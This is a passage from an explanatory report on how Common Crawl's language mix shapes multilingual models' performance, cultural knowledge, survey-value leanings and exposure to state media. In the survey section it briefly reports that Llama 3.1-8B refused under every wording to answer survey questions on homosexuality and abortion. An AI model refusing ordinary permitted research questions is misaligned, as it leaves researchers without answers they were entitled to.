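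These correlations don't prove that more pages would raise a language's score, because languages with many pages also tend to get more attention in post-training, when developers train a model on instructions and feedback. Burkert and colleagues put ten languages, including Korean and Arabic, in a top group that every major lab specifically trains and tests for.

### Experiments with the language mix

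Researchers can separate these influences by training models on mixtures they control. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues did this in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), using models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and 30 languages from mC4. They varied the share of English in the text from 0 to 100 percent and measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen.

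One series of experiments fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in other languages. Average loss in the other languages barely changed until English reached about 40 percent, and then it rose. Another series kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English. Performance in those languages stayed about the same even when English made up 60 percent of the total.

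English's 41 percent share of Common Crawl therefore probably does little harm in itself. Gujarati has too few pages, and deleting English pages would not add any. However, the averages give more weight to large languages, so they could hide losses in small ones.

English text can help a model learn a language that has little text of its own. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) simulated such a language by limiting Arabic to 200 million distinct tokens, and ran about 1,000 training experiments with and without English. For a model with 1.43 billion parameters, adding English reduced the loss on Arabic by 12.9 percent, while carefully tuning the training settings reduced it by 3.1 percent. The best mixture for this model was 10 percent Arabic. The smallest model, with 150 million parameters, gained nothing from English.

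Adding English also helped the larger model answer science questions in Arabic. Its accuracy rose by 6.3 points from 31.1 percent, which was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Jeha and colleagues estimate that mixing in English helped as much as having 2 to 3 times the Arabic text when judged by loss, and 2 to 13 times when judged by accuracy. The estimate from accuracy is less reliable because the questions were machine-translated from English. The mixed models could also train on far more text in total, up to about 97 billion tokens at the largest size, compared with 20 billion for Arabic alone.

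This benefit depends on text in the target language being scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which covers German, French and Swahili, reports no benefit from mixing when that text is unlimited.

Some languages also help each other more than others do. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments on text from Common Crawl, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how one language affects another, they compared a model trained on the target language alone with one trained half on each. If the first reaches a certain loss after d tokens and the second after b tokens, the score is

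(2d − b) / d.

A score of zero means that the second language neither helped nor hurt, because the mixed model needed twice as many tokens in total and so the same amount of the target language. A positive score means that the second language helped.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Sharing a script made a large difference, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so the typical partner slowed learning somewhat. Urdu and Pashto combined badly with every other language, which suggests that the gains in the Arabic experiment may not carry over to every language with little text.

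When a language has very little text, adding text in a closely related language can help more than adding English. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian helped about equally until the main language made up half of the text. Beyond that, Russian helped slightly more, and the two together worked best.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model on English first weakens its performance in other languages. In *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), small models whose training text was 80 percent English scored 46.6 in Dutch when trained on all their languages together, but 40.8 when trained on English alone first. Foroutan and colleagues found that starting with English had no lasting effect on how well a 3-billion-parameter model handled other languages.

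### The cost of adding languages

Languages also compete for room in a model with a fixed number of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the curse of multilinguality, and they disagree about how large it is. Longpre and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β,

where L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in that language. L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and A, B and the exponents are constants estimated from the experiments (α here is unrelated to the one in mT5's sampling formula).

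The value of φ was 0.11, so adding languages uses up some of the model's capacity, and ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages with no loss in any, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less text per language. The calculation assumes equal amounts of every language and no repetition, which real web data can't provide for a language like Yoruba.

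Foroutan and colleagues found that adding languages to the training data did almost no harm to a model's performance. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40 percent of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When they boosted small languages about as strongly as mT5 did, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute these increases mainly to the poor quality of the text in small languages.

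The result for natural proportions is only partly reassuring, because the added languages have so little text that they barely reduce the first 25 languages' share of the training data, and the model presumably learns little of the added languages.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found a much larger drop in accuracy in a small model that turns informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. The model was usually most accurate with one to four languages, and its accuracy fell by about 40 percent as the number rose to twelve. When Rahbar held the total amount of training text constant, accuracy began to fall sooner and fell further.

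Model size explains part of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues compared mT5 with T5, its English-only predecessor, on questions in English. The smallest mT5 trailed the smallest T5 by 2.5 points (84.7 to 87.2), but the gap between the largest versions was only 0.6 (95.6 to 96.2). The measure and the set-up also matter. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026), a study of models that turn text into numerical representations, found a loss from covering many languages in some set-ups but not in others. Commercial models are much larger than those in any of these experiments, so covering many languages should reduce their performance less, provided the text is good.

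### From the archive to commercial models

Most leading developers do not disclose their models' training data, and the few published language mixes differ greatly from Common Crawl's. Longpre and colleagues found only one report from a commercial lab that discussed how multilingual training scales, the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3. Only 8 percent of Llama 3's training tokens were not English, compared with nearly 60 percent of Common Crawl's pages and 94 percent of mT5's training text. A language's share of Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to its share of an undisclosed training set.

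Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers, which may find pages that Common Crawl misses. They can license books and news archives, translate English text or have a model write new text. How much of this they do for Gujarati or Amharic is not public. Translation can help small models. When Xue and colleagues added machine-translated examples to mT5's English training for a question-answering task, the smallest version's average score rose from 35 to 48, while the largest version's rose only from 81 to 83. However, these were examples of the task, not pretraining text.

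Some languages also have more datasets than the major catalogues list. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, searched research papers for datasets in 141 widely spoken languages that have few or none in two major catalogues. They found 609 datasets in 53 of these languages, and 356 of the datasets were still openly available. Because they counted datasets and not words, it is unclear how much these would add to a model's training.

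Burkert and colleagues found that scores closely follow Common Crawl, even though training mixes differ so much. The most likely reason is that a language with few pages in the archive usually has little text anywhere else. If so, the correlation mostly reflects how much has been written and put online, and a better crawl would help only to the extent that it found text developers do not already have.

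The gap between languages has narrowed in newer models. In Burkert and colleagues' translation test, the average for the ten least supported languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the earliest and latest models, while the average for the ten best supported rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the least supported group. Some of the narrowing occurred because the best supported languages had little room left to improve, but the rise of 0.18 in the least supported group is a real gain.

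More text may not be the only cause of that gain. Burkert and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answered improved translation in all 27 of their comparisons, by 0.05 on average, with no change to its pretraining data.

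## Effects on cultural knowledge and values in models

A model can write a language well and still know little about the people who speak it. Researchers use "cultural bias" for at least three problems, and a model can have one without the others.

A model may have less knowledge of some places than of others, which a researcher could test with questions such as "What do people in Turkmenistan traditionally wear to a wedding?" A model may also treat one culture's customs as the default when the user has not mentioned a country. To test for that, a researcher could ask for the 100 greatest singers of all time and count how many come from each country. A model's answers to questions about values may also be closer to some populations' answers than to others'. One such question, included in the long-running international World Values Survey, is whether most people can be trusted.

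### Knowledge of places and customs

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) prompted OLMo-7B, a model with public pretraining data, to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures, then searched that data for the dishes and garments the model named. The model named more items that it had memorised in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the data. For some rare cultures, it named no such items. It also favoured items that are extremely common in the data, whichever culture the prompt was about. The study covers one model and its pretraining data as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from Common Crawl.

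Tests of other models suggest the same. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) cites BLEnD, a 2024 test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries, on which models did better for cultures with a larger presence online.

The pattern has exceptions. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. This tests the models' knowledge, because they predicted other people's answers instead of giving their own. The answers place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The error is the straight-line distance between a country's predicted and actual positions.

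The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, and the models' average errors ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also had among the five largest errors. Japanese has about eight times as many pages in Common Crawl as Persian, so page counts can't explain this ranking.

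Counting mentions can mislead too. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) used the Arabic and English parts of mC4 as a stand-in for undisclosed training data, and compared how often names and other cultural terms appear there with how well models answered questions about them. In Arabic, models struggled with some of the most frequent terms, partly because many have other meanings. The name Karim, for example, is also the word for "generous", and Arabic has no capital letters to tell them apart. Some terms also match words in other languages written in Arabic script. A high count may therefore include many texts unrelated to the person or custom.

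### Defaults when no country is named

*Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models' defaults by asking them for "Top 100" lists of musicians. The lists leaned towards Western countries, and prompting in Chinese did not significantly increase mentions of China. According to the study, users may expect such lists, so the skew is not always a mistake.

A Western default is harder to defend when the context is not Western. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe a 2024 study in which Naous and colleagues substituted Western and Arab names or items in Arabic text to see which ones models favoured. The models tended to favour the Western ones, even when they were trained only on Arabic. Adding more Arabic text may therefore not be enough to remove the default, since much Arabic writing is about Western people and products.

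Daryani and colleagues also measured the models' default position by asking how "a population of adults" would answer, without naming a country. These positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from those of the 40 countries. A guess at the centre of the map would have been off by about 0.40 units, so the models' default was further from most countries than a global average would be.

### Survey answers

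In 2024, Tao and colleagues made the best-known comparison of models' own answers with survey data. They gave five of OpenAI's GPT models ten survey questions and placed the answers on a map with 107 countries, according to Nguyen and Ahmad. The models' answers clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Later models show a similar lean. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different values questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most were closest to the United States when the prompt did not specify a culture. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao and colleagues' test with twelve models, some from Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the half that emphasises self-expression. On the other axis they ranged from −1.7 to 4.0, so they don't all resemble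 the same countries.

A model's country of origin does not predict its answers in any simple way. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models from different regions with survey respondents in three countries, and no model matched its home population best.

Critics object that the answers are too unstable to reveal a model's values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or changing the form of the reply, often shifted answers more than the real differences between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability of each model on each question with the ratio

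NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between different models' average answers. If the first two were 0.2 and 0.7 points and the models differed by 0.6, the ratio would be 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on their map, which has a larger scale than Daryani and colleagues' and on which 2.4 units is comparable to the distance between real countries.

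This objection is strong against reading much into one model's exact position, but weaker against the lean that models share. The ratio's denominator measures how far models differ from one another, not how far they differ from people. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio very high, even though the lean was real.

Better methods also reduce the noise. Daryani and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer and averaged ten replies. They cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which probabilities from original and altered prompts correlated above 0.96. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends letting the model reason before it answers and collecting dozens of replies, because the choice of method can make a model look either more or less like the survey respondents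 than it is.

*The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent pairs of countries internally with how similar the countries' survey answers are. Across 903 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographic distance alone reached 0.25. These results suggest that models have information about national differences, but do not show whose values the models express by default.

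### Using the local language or naming the country

Switching the prompt to the local language does little to close the gap. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the distance between a model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the distance for a plain English prompt and how much each change to the prompt reduced it. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from people's answers.

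| Model | Distance, plain English prompt | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

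Asking for a prediction about a named country worked best for three of the models and closed 6 to 21 percent of the gap. The improvement was largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on democracy and trust in institutions.

Daryani and colleagues found a much larger effect, with errors falling 61 to 71 percent when the prompt named the country. The measures explain at least part of the difference. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the full spread of people's answers, so some distance always remains. If 60 percent of a country says yes and 40 percent says no, a model that answers yes is 0.4 away. Daryani and colleagues instead asked the model for the full spread of answers and compared averages, which an accurate model can match almost exactly.

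Naming the country therefore helps a researcher or user who wants to know what people there think. It helps less when someone in Nairobi mentions being Kenyan and then asks for advice, a situation closer to the condition where Wedgwood and colleagues only stated the user's country. Users who never mention where they live get no benefit.

### Causes other than the crawl

None of these survey comparisons traced a model's answers to its training text. Tao and colleagues attributed the Western lean to the composition of that text, which is plausible but inferred. Attributing it to Common Crawl in particular requires a further inference, because the developers don't disclose what they trained on.

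Post-training is the main rival explanation. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that people who rate a model's answers bring their own backgrounds to the task, and that clients and managers often decide which values the ratings should reward. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1-8B refused under every wording to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. These refusals almost certainly come from post-training, because a model fresh from pretraining merely continues text.

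Governments can also intervene directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. A developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules at once, so *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* calls these influences hard to separate. Researchers could separate some of them by giving the same survey to a model before and after post-training, or by training otherwise identical models on different regional mixes of Common Crawl, but none of the survey studies above did either.

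Training may also exaggerate a skew in the text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) suggests that a dominant culture can make up a larger share of a model's output than of its training data. OLMo tends to name very common items for any culture, which is consistent with this.

Tests can also be skewed, which can hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Zahra and colleagues examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 factual questions. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 are about when a town was founded, and all 117 came from one contributor. Only 234 questions concern the rest of the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), so a model could fail all of them and lose just 5.4 percentage points. Zahra and colleagues also claim that every question depends on English-language sources, though they acknowledged in their scoring that alternatives exist.

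Rankings based on users' votes have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Of 600 sampled conversations from the site, 76.3 percent were in English, while Zahra and colleagues put English speakers at 25.9 percent of internet users. Daryani and colleagues also lacked at least one component of the map position for nine of the 40 countries they studied, often because the survey had no answers on a sensitive subject such as homosexuality.

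### State media and the range of views

More text in a language does not necessarily bring more points of view. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset filtered from Common Crawl, comes from state media. The researchers started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest a web address for each outlet, then checked the addresses by hand and searched for replacements for the wrong ones. They then extracted every page whose domain matched one of the 1,183 addresses.

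| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Part of these from government-controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Turkmen | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 91.4 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 0.2 | 74.8 |

"State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters, which supply nearly all of the Hausa and Nynorsk pages. Some of the controlled outlets belong to a foreign government rather than that of the country where people speak the language. One is Radio Free Asia, which is funded by the United States and has a Uyghur service, so the Uyghur figure may combine Chinese and American state media.

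Li and colleagues warn that their page counts depend on what Common Crawl could crawl and what FineWeb2's filters kept, and don't measure how much an outlet publishes or how many people it reaches. Countries such as India, where state media is mainly radio and television, are underrepresented or missing. The balance also changes when publishers block crawlers. In the English dataset, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, and much of the final jump occurred because independent publishers began blocking crawlers. State media as a whole made up only 0.2 percent of English pages by then.

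Matching domains probably misses much of the text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, instead searched CulturaX, another dataset derived from Common Crawl, for wording shared with Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, and only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news domains. Matches from those domains therefore make up about 0.2 percent of the Chinese text, similar to Li and colleagues' figure for FineWeb2, although the two studies define state media differently. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders and political institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

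Waight and colleagues also tested whether such text can change a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics, or random Chinese documents from CulturaX. Every version then received the same standard post-training in English, so differences between the versions must come from the added text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the effect could be smaller on a model trained on plenty of Chinese text.

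Commercial models show the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese ones more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 other countries, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to give more pro-government answers in the national language than in English if the country had low press freedom. Chinese regulation of AI companies can't explain this, since both developers are American. The comparison is still a correlation, and public opinion in a language may differ from English-language opinion for reasons other than state control.

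Some developers have responded by filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports special filtering of Russian text for state propaganda and for topics on which the law suppresses other views. For example, Russia's restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda make it risky to publish views that depart from the state's, so a larger crawl of Russian sites would mostly collect more text that agrees with the state.
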